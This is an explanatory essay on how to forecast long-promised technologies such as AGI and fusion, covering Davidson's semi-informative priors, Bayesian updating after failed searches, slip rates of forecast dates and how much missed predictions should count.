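A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, and gives mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate ten-year forecasts as possible examples. It should also apply to fusion, since a fusion plant and AGI have each been the goal of a serious scientific field for about the same length of time. If we count each calendar year as an attempt and use the same starting odds,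 the two get almost the same forecast. To get different forecasts, we would have to change the starting odds or what counts as an attempt.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson first measures effort by research time and defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI.

He justifies the percentage with a standard economic model of research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, then

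rate of increase of A = δ × L × A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects current research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If it is negative, they make them harder, perhaps because people find the easy ideas first. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which suggests that φ is less than 1. In that case, the solution is

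A = k × R^(1/(1−φ)),

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% increase in R now raises A by a fixed percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, it raises A by about 2%. Davidson then assumes that every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every 1% increase in total research does too.

Counting each researcher-year as one trial causes two problems when a field grows exponentially. Most of the researcher-years fall in the most recent period, so the forecast has a sharp peak at a particular time, perhaps 50 years after the start instead of 30 or 70, even though the forecaster has no idea how much work AGI needs. And after 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort without success, the forecaster would still be as confident as ever that AGI would arrive in the next year. Counting percentage increases in total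 research avoids both problems, and it suits somebody who is unsure whether AGI needs twice as much research as people have done or a thousand times as much.

If research grows at a constant percentage rate, each year contains the same number of trials. Counting calendar years is therefore equivalent to assuming that a field grows at a typical rate. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical, which was the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the two decades before his report. At that rate, total research grows about 2.5 times as many percentage steps in a year as it would in a typical field. The 64 years before 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 ordinary years of further attempts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and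 one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

1 − (299 + 159)/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%,

or about twice the result for calendar years.

Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the forecast rises because the starting odds are low. The extra failures barely lower an already pessimistic estimate, while each extra chance raises the forecast. With Laplace's starting odds of 1/2, the two effects would cancel, and the forecast would stay at about 20%.

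The result depends on data that Davidson considers poor. Estimates of growth in AI research ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the chance by 2036 between 3% and 11%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, the central figure falls from 8% to 5%. The growth must also end, because at 11% a year the number of AI researchers would eventually exceed the world's population. Once the number of researchers stops growing, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total research done so far and therefore contains fewer trials. The same would apply to any field with a flat budget, and more so to one whose funding fell for long periods, as fusion's did in the United States.

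Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to train a single AI system. This produces many more trials, because the price of computing had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and spending on the largest systems was rising quickly. The largest system in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost around $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that computing would become another 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run that year would cost $100 million on a conservative estimate or $100 billion on an aggressive one.

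He then needed starting odds for a 1% increase in computing, and one way to get them was to compare computing with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so one doubling of research seemed to have the same effect as about five doublings of computing. On this basis, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% with conservative spending and 13% with aggressive spending.

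Another way is to make guesses from biology, which Davidson admits goes somewhat against the spirit of a method that ignores how AI might work. One of his hypotheses gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Another gives it an even chance only by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10¹⁷ times as much. The evolution hypothesis gave the higher forecast, 17% against 12%, although it sounds far more pessimistic. This is because he combined it with a very late start date, assuming that nobody could have succeeded before training runs matched two weeks of a brain's activity. AI developers had only recently passed that point, so there were hardly any failures to count.

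He averaged several approaches and got a central estimate of 15% for trials based on computing. Counting effort instead of years therefore doubled his forecast from 4% to 8%, or nearly quadrupled it to 15%.

### When the difficulty could be almost anything

In 2014 work that Davidson cites, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt offered a simpler model for problems of unknown difficulty. If we do not know even roughly how much effort a problem needs, each doubling of the total effort should have about the same chance of solving it. The required effort then has a *log-uniform distribution*, which gives equal probability to equal percentage increases between a lower and an upper limit.

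Both men count effort in percentages, but they disagree about how failure should change the odds of success. Suppose we are sure that AGI needs between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ computing operations. That range covers 20 tenfold steps, so if all are equally likely to contain the answer, each has a 5% chance. If the first ten fail, the remaining ten share all of the probability, and each has a 10% chance. Failure therefore makes success on the next step more likely when there is an upper limit. Davidson's formula puts no limit on the difficulty, and each failure is a sign that the problem is harder than it seemed, so failure always makes success on the next step less likely.

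Neither model is right for every problem. Davidson's formula works badly when there is an upper limit on the effort needed. If a forecaster is 90% sure that 20 tenfold steps will be enough and enters this into the formula with one virtual success, it gives more than a 50% chance of success within the first three steps, which nothing in the forecaster's belief supports. Davidson recommends the log-uniform distribution in such cases. His own log-uniform model uses the biological limits above and reserves a 20% chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution used. Averaged over his two spending assumptions, it gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2036, the highest of his central estimates. The choice of model therefore depends on whether anyone knows an amount of effort that would almost certainly be enough. For AGI, Davidson found the argument from evolution worth considering but not convincing.

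### The 2021 results

Davidson published the report on 25 March 2021. For his central forecast, he gave a weight of 30% each to trials based on calendar years, researcher-years and computing, and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never exist. He then used Bayes' rule to reduce the weight on any view that made AGI likely by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The chance by 2036 ranged from 1% with pessimistic choices for all the inputs to 18% with optimistic ones.

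Allowing for "never" had a much milder effect than in Haldane's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, each calendar year counts as a trial, and the initial chance that AGI is impossible is 20%, 64 failures raise that chance only to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they raise it to 67%, and the forecast for 2036 is lower than with 1/50. Davidson treats this as a reason to avoid high starting odds, because such a large shift towards "impossible" seems implausible to him.

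Davidson calculated these numbers for someone who knew only that AGI did not exist at the end of 2020 and who relied on forecasts of research and spending from that time. He also calculated that the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI still did not exist at the end of 2025, as turned out to be the case.

Most of that drop comes from having fewer years left, rather than from learning from failure. In the simplest version, which treats each calendar year as a trial and uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, five more failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/369. The chance by 2036 still falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, mainly because 11 years remain instead of 16. Anyone who misses this when comparing the forecasts could easily overestimate how discouraging those five years should be.

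### Objections

Open Philanthropy published three reviews with the report, by Hájek and Strasser, by the economist Robin Hanson, and by the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, starts by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. The concern is reasonable for a report this long that depends so much on a single judgment about starting odds.

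Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Anson Ho's explanation of the report, misstates Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. The guess was 1/300, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made that chance about 15%. Ho does identify the parts that matter most, which are the choice of reference classes and the increase in probability from counting effort instead of years.

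A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless" and not even semi-informative, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later trials. Davidson's report partly answers this. He uses trials as a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will need, which a forecaster could also choose directly. He does not believe that AI research is literally a series of separate attempts with a constant chance of success. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is then shorthand for an even chance of AGI within about 300 years of the start. Using monthly trials instead of yearly ones lowers the odds for each trial but leaves the forecast the same. This answers the complaint about the first trial, but the forecast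 may still be mostly a guess about those 300 years.

Another worry is that the same method would give respectable odds to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. No serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people began searching many centuries ago, few resources go into the search today, and there are good reasons to think the stone is impossible. Humans, by contrast, are proof that general intelligence can exist. These distinctions are sensible, but they show how much the result depends on judgments the forecaster makes before using the formula. Davidson suggested testing whether the method would have given accurate probabilities for technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he left that test for future research.

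One reviewer objected to expressing such uncertain beliefs as a single probability. We would give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads if we knew it was fair, and also if we knew nothing about its bias, but we should be much less confident in the second case. Averaging over many sets of inputs hides this difference. The reviewer also suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors the report had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research. Davidson accepted that his results were only one perspective. He replied that averaging is appropriate for somebody who wants to maximize expected value, but conceded that people using more cautious decision rules might need the separate probabilities. For example, somebody who wanted to avoid the worst regrets might prepare for early AGI because one plausible set of inputs made it likely, even if the average did not.

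The objection Davidson discusses most is that research happens in stages. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many earlier discoveries were missing, yet his basic formula gives the first year the highest chance of success (he discusses this further in his reply to Hájek and Strasser). His main response is to model AGI as several independent achievements that must all succeed, each with its own first-trial probability. He adjusts the odds so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays at about 25%. The chance of success is then very low at the start, rises for some decades, and later declines slowly. By 2020 the difference from the basic formula is modest. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% for the basic formula.

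The forecast goes up because the probability that used to fall in the earliest years has moved to later ones. This increase also depends on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements are still missing, and knowing the number can change the result completely. Suppose that in 2020 three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous starting odds, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one is missing.

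That is a far stronger reason for doubt than 64 years of failure alone, but it requires the forecaster to know what is missing and to believe that the missing parts are mostly independent. Davidson considers full independence an aggressive assumption. If AI researchers had already completed 997 of 1,000 necessary steps, a forecaster who assumed independence would not use that success to raise the odds of completing the last three.

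## Whether a long wait makes success more or less likely soon

In Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it, every failure lowers the hazard rate because both assume that every trial has the same, unknown chance of success.

Let m be the forecaster's average estimate of the chance of success, p, before a trial. If the trial fails, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by 1 − p, and some algebra gives the new average:

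m − Var(p)/(1 − m).

Var(p), the variance, measures how uncertain the forecaster is about p. It can't be negative, so under these assumptions a failure can't raise the estimate. With Laplace's uniform prior, m is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, so the first failure lowers the estimate by 1/6, to 1/3. If the forecaster already knows p exactly, the variance is zero and a failure doesn't change the estimate. But if the trials differ from one another, the argument doesn't apply, and a failure can make the next trial more likely to succeed.

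### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, give an everyday example. Someone is looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that their assistant put it in one of the eight drawers of their desk, each equally likely. They open the drawers one by one. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

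Call the initial probability L₀ and the number of drawers n. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first i drawers are all empty is (n − i)/n. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule therefore gives "in the desk" a weight of L₀(n − i)/n and "somewhere else" a weight of 1 − L₀. These add up to (n − iL₀)/n, and dividing the first weight by this sum gives

chance that the letter is in the desk = (n − i)L₀/(n − iL₀).

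The n − i unopened drawers share this probability equally, so

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀/(n − iL₀).

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

We can see why by imagining ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers in the desk and two elsewhere. Each empty drawer rules out one place. After seven empty drawers, only the last drawer and the two places elsewhere remain, so each has a one in three chance. Before the search began, the last drawer had the same 10% chance as each of the others.

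### Seven empty decades

The same reasoning applies to decades instead of drawers. Suppose that in 1950 a forecaster gives some technology an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, spread evenly over the eight decades. By 2020, seven of them have passed without success. The chance that the technology will arrive by 2030 has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the chance that it will arrive in the next ten years has risen from 10% to 33%.

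In 1950 the forecaster gave even odds that the technology would arrive by 2000. After a decade without it, the even-odds date becomes 2005, and it moves five years later with each further empty decade, reaching 2030 in 2010. A critic could cite these shifting dates as evidence of incompetence, although the forecaster has only followed Bayes' rule.

Gwern, a writer who transcribed the chapter for his website, thinks the desk problem answers a common way of scoffing at past technology forecasts. Enthusiasts can seem unable to learn if each failed decade makes them more excited about the next one. The desk problem shows that this response can be consistent. But the defense is limited, because consistency also requires them to become less confident that the technology will arrive by the final date. Someone who was 80% sure in 1950 that it would arrive by 2030, and was still 80% sure in 2020,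 would need some other good news to justify that confidence.

Forecasts for the years after 2030 also depend on what the remaining 20% stands for. If it means "never", the chance of success drops to zero after 2030. If it means that success is equally likely in either of the two decades after 2030, failure in the 2020s would raise the chance for the 2030s to 50%, and another failure would make success in the 2040s certain. Both versions give the same forecasts up to 2030, so we couldn't use failures before then to work out which is right.

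Falk and colleagues found that people are bad at this kind of reasoning. They gave two problems each to 36 undergraduates and 25 students in their last year of high school. One problem was about the desk, and the other was about a late-night bus that had a 60% chance of still running. Of the 61 students, 35 recognized that the overall chance falls, and 27 recognized that the chance for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody who gave numbers got them right.

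In 81 of the 122 answers, students mistakenly held one of the probabilities fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others compared the desk to a lottery or to the sex of successive babies. The researchers suspect that the students had learned in introductory statistics that past coin flips don't affect later ones, and wrongly applied that lesson to the desk.

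A drawing of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped students a lot. In one follow-up, 18 of 54 students solved this version, and in another, 109 students answered 56% of the questions correctly. But none of these 163 students then solved the equivalent bus problem. Technology forecasters are more like people waiting for a bus, because they can't see how many places are left to look. The students only wrote down probabilities, though, and might have done better if they had been betting money or waiting for a real bus.

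### What "still 30 years away" would mean

Suppose a forecaster says a technology is 30 years away, and says the same thing 30 years later. Whether this is bad news depends on how the hazard rate (the chance of success in a given year if the technology hasn't yet succeeded) changes during the wait.

The hazard rate rises in a search with a known end. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so his chance of finding it in the next bust rises with each one he smashes and reaches 100% at the last. If a technology is certain to arrive within 60 years and all dates are equally likely, the average wait is 30 years. After 30 years without success, the average remaining wait should be 15 years. A forecaster who still says 30 must now think the technology could take another 60 years, and should be able to explain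 what bad news added 30 years to the latest possible date.

Real searches can work this way. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes how analysts updated a map of possible locations after four unsuccessful stages of searching in 2009 and 2010. French investigators used the updated map to plan the search that succeeded in 2011. Unlike the wreck, which had to be somewhere, the thing a research program is looking for may not exist.

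*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) allows for that possibility. In its model, an innovation is feasible with some probability, and if it is feasible, exactly one of infinitely many research projects will produce it. After some projects have failed, the chance that the innovation is feasible is given by the desk formula, with the share of projects tried in place of the share of drawers opened. Each failure makes the innovation less likely to be feasible but makes each remaining project more likely to work.

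The projects differ in cost, with no upper limit. Benkert and Letina prove that a rational researcher will then try the cheapest first and, once started, will never give up before finding the innovation. But the researcher will put less and less effort into each round. The chance of success per project therefore keeps rising, while the chance per year eventually falls towards zero. A forecaster who applies the desk problem to calendar time has to assume that the later drawers are as easy to open as the earlier ones.

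A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, so its expected time to decay stays the same however long it has already lasted. A forecast of "30 years" can therefore be correct every time it is repeated. Physicists know the rate because they have observed huge numbers of identical atoms. But we can observe only one civilization trying to build a fusion plant, so a forecaster who claims a constant hazard rate of one in thirty per year has to explain where the number came from.

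If the hazard rate might be constant but nobody knows its value, the estimate of it falls as the wait grows, as it does under Laplace's rule. The time-invariant rule gives a median further wait of 30 years after 30 years of failure, and of 60 years after 60. A forecaster who says "30 years" both times is, by the second forecast, twice as optimistic as the length of the wait alone would justify. They may have a good reason, such as progress in the laboratory.

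### When the technology may be impossible

Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has already searched. If the letter is in her desk, she has the same one in eight chance of finding it each time she looks. After seven failures, there is still a 61% chance that it is there, because she has probably looked in some drawers twice. But the chance of finding it on the next look has fallen from 10% to 7.6%, because each failure makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk and she never rules out a drawer for good.

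A technology that might be impossible fits the same model if researchers have a constant chance of success each year whenever success is possible. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses it for AI agents that search records for information that may not be there. Let p be the initial probability that the target exists and α the chance that a single search finds it if it does. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

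pα(1 − α)ᵏ/(1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The denominator is the total probability of k failures. The part of it that comes from impossibility is 1 − p, so the probability that the target does not exist is

(1 − p)/(1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a technology is impossible and a 2% chance that it arrives each year if it is possible. After 70 years of failure, the chance that it is impossible has risen to 51%, and the chance of success in the next year has fallen from 1.6% to 1.0%. If we had instead expected a 10% chance each year, we would now be more than 99% sure that the technology was impossible. If we had expected 0.2% a year, the chance that it was impossible would have risen only to 22%.

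Davidson shows what goes wrong if a forecaster refuses to make this update. Imagine a red button that is equally likely to be one of two kinds: one has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press, and the other never makes a sound. Before the first press, the chance of a sound is 25%. If we ignore the silences and keep saying 25%, we imply a 58% chance of hearing a sound within three presses. But we also gave a 50% chance to the button never making a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't exceed 50%. Because our forecasts are inconsistent, somebody could offer us a set of bets on which we would be certain to lose money.

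The hazard rate can rise, however, even as it seems more likely that a technology is impossible. If the remaining 20% in the desk problem means "never", seven empty drawers raise the probability of "never" to 67%, but they also more than triple the chance of success in the next drawer. To predict what happens next, we also need to know whether past failures have ruled out places where success could have been.

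### Projects with several steps

A technology may need several discoveries in sequence. Suppose there are three steps, each with a constant hazard rate and an average duration of ten years. Success is impossible at first because nobody has finished the first two steps. The average wait at the start is 30 years.

Thirty years later the technology still doesn't exist. Someone who knows only this should give a 53% chance that one step is left, a 35% chance that two are left, and a 12% chance that all three are, which makes the average remaining wait about 16 years. But someone who also knows that researchers haven't finished even the first step should still expect to wait 30 more years, and someone who knows that only the last step is left should expect to wait 10. These forecasts differ by up to a factor of three, even though all three forecasters know the technology hasn't arrived, because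 they know different things about the steps.

That example assumes we know how hard each step is, but usually we don't, and a long wait may mean that one step is very hard. Davidson simulated a sequential model in which each step has its own unknown difficulty, again keeping the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same as in his basic formula. The results resemble those of his model with several independent achievements, but the chance of success stays low for longer. With ten steps, the annual chance overtakes the basic formula's after about 50 years, and the two then stay within a factor of about two of each other. Adding more steps keeps the chance low for longer, though he rejects versions in which someone in 1956 could have been confident that AGI would not arrive by 2020.

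This agreement also depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. In Davidson's example of three independent achievements still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 0.8%. Knowing what is missing matters much less over a century. The chance by 2120 is 22% with the same three achievements missing and 61% with only one missing.

### Evidence that could separate the cases

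A forecaster who says that success is now more likely because so many approaches have failed needs to know roughly how many are left, and that the failed ones really are dead ends. Both are hard to establish in research. An approach may fail because its materials or computers weren't good enough, in which case somebody may have to try it again. New ideas also add approaches to try. An upper limit on the effort required would help, which is why Davidson's model based on the computation used by evolution gave a rising chance of success.

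When people can measure how far a technology has progressed and how quickly it is improving, Davidson recommends extrapolating from those measurements instead of using his formula. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose at a fairly steady rate for decades. If forecasters keep predicting "30 years" while a relevant measure improves steadily, they may simply have underestimated how much progress was needed. If the measure has barely changed, the work has stalled.

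Some technologies would also give advance warning. Davidson points out that we would see clear signs long before a large civilization existed on Mars. Until those signs appear, the chance of such a civilization appearing next year is close to zero, whatever probability a formula based on past failures gives, so it makes more sense to forecast when the signs will appear.

A single demonstration can settle whether something is possible, which decades of failure can't do. The National Ignition Facility's 2022 result showed that a laboratory could pass scientific breakeven in fusion, but it left open whether a fusion power plant could run at a competitive price.

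Finding out whether a hazard rate is constant or falling is harder, because each technology arrives for the first time only once. Comparing many similar technologies could show whether those that had already taken a long time succeeded less often each year, but the success rate can fall even if none of them becomes harder. Suppose half have a 10% chance each year and the other half a 1% chance. In the first year, 5.5% will succeed. After 20 years, most of the easy ones will have succeeded, and about 2.2% of the rest will succeed in the next year, although no technology's chance has changed. A forecaster who can't tell which half their technology belongs to should use the falling rate, but one who has good evidence that it is among the easy ones should still say 10%.

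## What missed dates show about the forecasters

The methods so far used only the time or effort that had gone by without success. Critics of a long-promised technology usually also have a list of predicted arrival dates that it missed. Those dates add little reason for pessimism about the technology beyond the years it has already failed to arrive.

Suppose people have worked on a technology for 60 years without success. At the start, after 20 years and after 40 years, they promised it within the next 20. The time-invariant rule gives a 20/(60+20) = 25% chance of success in the next 20 years. Treating each promise as a trial under Laplace's original rule gives three failures and a chance of 1/5, or 20%. Both estimates already take the same 60 years of failure into account. A critic who multiplies the 25% by 1/5, because promises about this technology so rarely come true, gets 5% and counts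 every failed year twice.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives a simpler example. If a pundit says that Fidel Castro is about to die and Castro survives, we should go back to the actuarial table, which gives the risk of death at his age. The pundit's mistake is no reason to think that Castro will outlive other men of his age and health. There is no actuarial table for fusion or AGI, so the nearest equivalent is the estimate we would have made without listening to pundits, based on a reference class and the failures so far. Missed dates should move us back towards that estimate, but not below it.

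### Three missed dates

Suppose a field's forecasters are either informative, in which case half of their dates are right, or uninformative, in which case a tenth are. We start with even odds. An informative forecaster misses k dates in a row with probability 0.5ᵏ and an uninformative one with probability 0.9ᵏ, so Bayes' rule gives

chance that they are informative = 0.5ᵏ/(0.5ᵏ + 0.9ᵏ).

| Independent misses | Chance that the forecasters are informative | Chance that their next date is right |
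|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |

The last column can't fall below 10%, however many dates the forecasters miss, because even an uninformative forecaster is right by luck that often. To go lower, we would need evidence about the technology itself. The fact that it hasn't arrived yet is such evidence, but we can't count it again if we already used it to estimate the 10%.

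The table assumes that the misses are independent. If all three forecasters had repeated a single source, there would be only one miss, and the chance that the forecasters are informative would fall to 36% instead of 15%. Most real lists of missed dates are somewhere in between. Ten physicists who gave the same date in 1971 could all have been wrong because they overlooked the same obstacle, even if they had never spoken to each other. Dates given decades apart are more nearly independent, but they usually come from different people, and a missed date from 1971 is evidence against the forecasts of a company founded in 2020 only if the company makes them in much the same way.

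How quickly we should lose trust also depends on how confident the forecasters were. If informative forecasters should be right 90% of the time, three misses leave only a 0.1% chance that a forecaster is informative. If they should be right 15% of the time, barely more often than uninformative forecasters, the chance is still 46%.

Alexander makes the same point with two invented warnings. In one, people worry that each new kind of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% risk of nuclear escalation. Someone who initially thought this view was as likely to be right as the view that there was no risk should still give it a 48.5% chance after three new kinds of weapon have been sent without escalation. In the other, a pundit says before every election that there is a 90% chance that the winners will rule as dictators. You think the risk is close to zero, but you trust her judgment as much as your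 own, so you settle on 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, your estimate should fall to 0.09%, which is close to what you thought before you took her view into account.

### When expert optimism was part of the prior

Sometimes the starting estimate we are supposed to return to was based partly on expert opinion. Davidson rejects first-trial probabilities for AGI below 1/3000, partly because most experts consider AGI feasible. If missed dates show that the experts were unreliable, the case for the starting estimate is also weaker, and the forecast can fall further without double counting.

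Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks AI researchers' optimism is equally likely to be well founded or worthless, and would choose a first-trial probability of 1/50 in the first case and 1/300 in the second. With one virtual success, the chance of 64 years without AGI is 43% if the optimism is well founded and 82% if it is worthless. By 2020, the probability that the optimism was well founded has therefore dropped from 50% to about 35%. The chance of AGI arriving by 2036 is 12% in the first case and 4% in the second, which gives a combined forecast of about 7% when weighted by the updated probabilities.

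The 7% estimate already accounts for 64 years without AGI, which lowered both the hazard rate and the trust in the researchers. Someone who dismisses the researchers completely, and so lowers the estimate to 4%, needs another reason, such as their record on other questions or a discovery that they had said whatever funders wanted to hear. Citing the absence of AGI again would count the same evidence twice.

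Missed dates are stronger evidence against experts' timelines than against their view that a technology is feasible. A physicist who was wrong about when a reactor would work may still be right that it can work, just as Buehler's students were right that they could finish their theses. A run of missed dates should therefore lower the prior less if it relied only on the experts' view of feasibility than if it relied on their dates.

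Missed dates for intermediate steps are another exception. Suppose a company promises a prototype by 2025 and a power plant by 2035. We learn almost nothing from the lack of a plant in 2026, because nobody expected one by then. But if there is no prototype either, we learn something about how difficult the work is.

### Slip rate and time-to-go

We have to wait for deadlines to pass before we can count missed predictions, but we can learn something sooner by watching how forecasters revise their dates.

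*Time-to-go* is the number of years between the date of a forecast and the arrival date it predicts. The *slip rate* is how many years the predicted date moves later per calendar year. If somebody predicts arrival in year D₁ when asked in year F₁, and in year D₂ when asked in year F₂,

slip rate = (D₂ − D₁)/(F₂ − F₁).

A slip rate of 0 means that the work is on schedule, and 1 means that the technology is always equally far away. Here is an invented series:

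| Year of forecast | Predicted arrival | Time-to-go | Slip rate since the last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2020 | 20 years | – |
| 2005 | 2023 | 18 years | 0.6 |
| 2010 | 2030 | 20 years | 1.4 |
| 2015 | 2032 | 17 years | 0.4 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 15 years | 0.6 |

By the end of 2020 this forecaster has missed only one date, but the predicted arrival has moved back 15 years in 20, an overall slip rate of 0.75. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the predicted wait will shrink by only a quarter of a year each year, so the remaining 15 years will take 15/(1 − 0.75) = 60 years, and the corrected forecast is 2080. That date is very sensitive to the slip rate, because a rate of 0.5 would give 2050, 0.9 would give 2170, and at 1 the technology would never arrive.

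Even a perfectly rational forecaster's dates can slip. In the desk problem with eight decades, the even-odds date moved five years later with each empty decade, a slip rate of 0.5. With a constant hazard rate, the slip rate is 1. Under the time-invariant rule, the median remaining wait equals the time already waited, so the slip rate is 2. Turchi's three remembered forecasts for fusion also imply a slip rate of 2.

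Dates slip in all three cases because we are looking only at technologies that haven't arrived. Suppose a technology has the same 1-in-30 chance of arriving every year, so the average wait is 30 years. Over the next year, there is a 29-in-30 chance that it doesn't arrive and the expected date moves one year later, and a 1-in-30 chance that it arrives 29 years before the expected date. These changes average out to zero, so the forecaster isn't biased. But if we look only at technologies people are still waiting for, we see the delays and none of the early arrivals.

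When forecasters keep predicting that a technology is the same number of years away, they may be biased, they may be learning honestly from new evidence, or the technology may have the same chance of arriving each year until it does. We need other evidence to tell these explanations apart.

A biased forecaster chooses how many years away to place a technology because the number is convenient, and keeps that number whatever happens in the laboratory. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020) argues that making a bad forecast matters less than continuing to make it after the data have refuted it. Its example is the US Department of Transportation, which kept issuing forecasts with the same bias.

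A forecast date can slip because the team has honestly learned more about the work. A team might plan 20 years of work, complete ten years' worth, and discover problems that will take ten more, leaving 20 years still to go. It should be able to list what it finished and what it found. Learning is a good explanation for one or two revisions, but it gets weaker with each further one. A team that has run into unexpected problems four times should allow for a fifth, even if nobody knows what it will be.

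If the hazard rate is constant, some technologies should arrive early. With a one-in-thirty chance of arrival each year, about 29% should arrive within ten years. If somebody said "30 years" about 20 unrelated technologies and none had arrived a decade later, a constant one-in-thirty rate would be hard to believe, because the chance of that happening would be only about 0.1%. We can't run this test on a single technology.

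### Who gives dates, and which dates spread

People who give dates in public often have a reason to give early ones. A company that needs money this year can raise it more easily for a product five years away than for one fifty years away.

The average published date would probably be too early even if every forecaster were honest. People who think a technology is impossible, or that its timing is too uncertain to estimate usefully, usually don't publish a date. Those who expect quick success are also more likely to join the field or start a company.

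Long-term forecasts in general may not share this bias. In a retrospective study for Open Philanthropy, Bryce Space and Technology found that long-term forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts based on trends were also more accurate than those based on expert opinion. A discount for optimism therefore makes sense when the forecaster has something to sell or the field has a record of predicting dates too early, but not for every long-range forecast.

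What the public hears also depends on which claims spread. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that his post got more than 100 million views within days, although more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023. His warning wasn't a dated prediction, but it shows that a claim's reach is a poor guide to whether it is new. Someone who saw only the popular posts might think several experts had independently reached the same conclusion that week.

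People tend to drop the uncertainty in a forecast when they repeat it. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in an essay from a Boston University lab, quote Elon Musk as saying early in 2026 that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, critics will probably add 2026 to the list of missed dates, and Musk can reply that he only said "might". Neither side will learn much, because "might" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance.

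A forecast with exact probabilities can still produce several different dates. If a technology has a one in thirty chance of arriving each year until it arrives, it has a 29% chance of arriving within 10 years, a median wait of about 20 years and an average wait of 30. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures, and the 10-year one makes the best headline. If forecasters always give the median, half of their dates should pass without the technology, so one in eight perfectly calibrated forecasters would miss three independent dates in a row.

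### Twenty years from climate catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied predictions of catastrophe caused by climate change. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon, they collected 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and the 68 made after 2000 put it an average of 21 years away.

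*Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left*, a University of Bath blog post, compares this pattern to the fusion joke, but the averages combine different people's predictions of different events, so they don't describe one date that kept slipping. They also hide a wide spread. At least 37 of the later predictions had expired by the end of 2020, even if all 11 early ones had too, and each of those 37 must have been for a date no more than 20 years away. If they averaged 10 years, the other 31 must have averaged about 34. The similar averages may only show that people who want action choose dates that are close enough to cause worry but still leave time to act.

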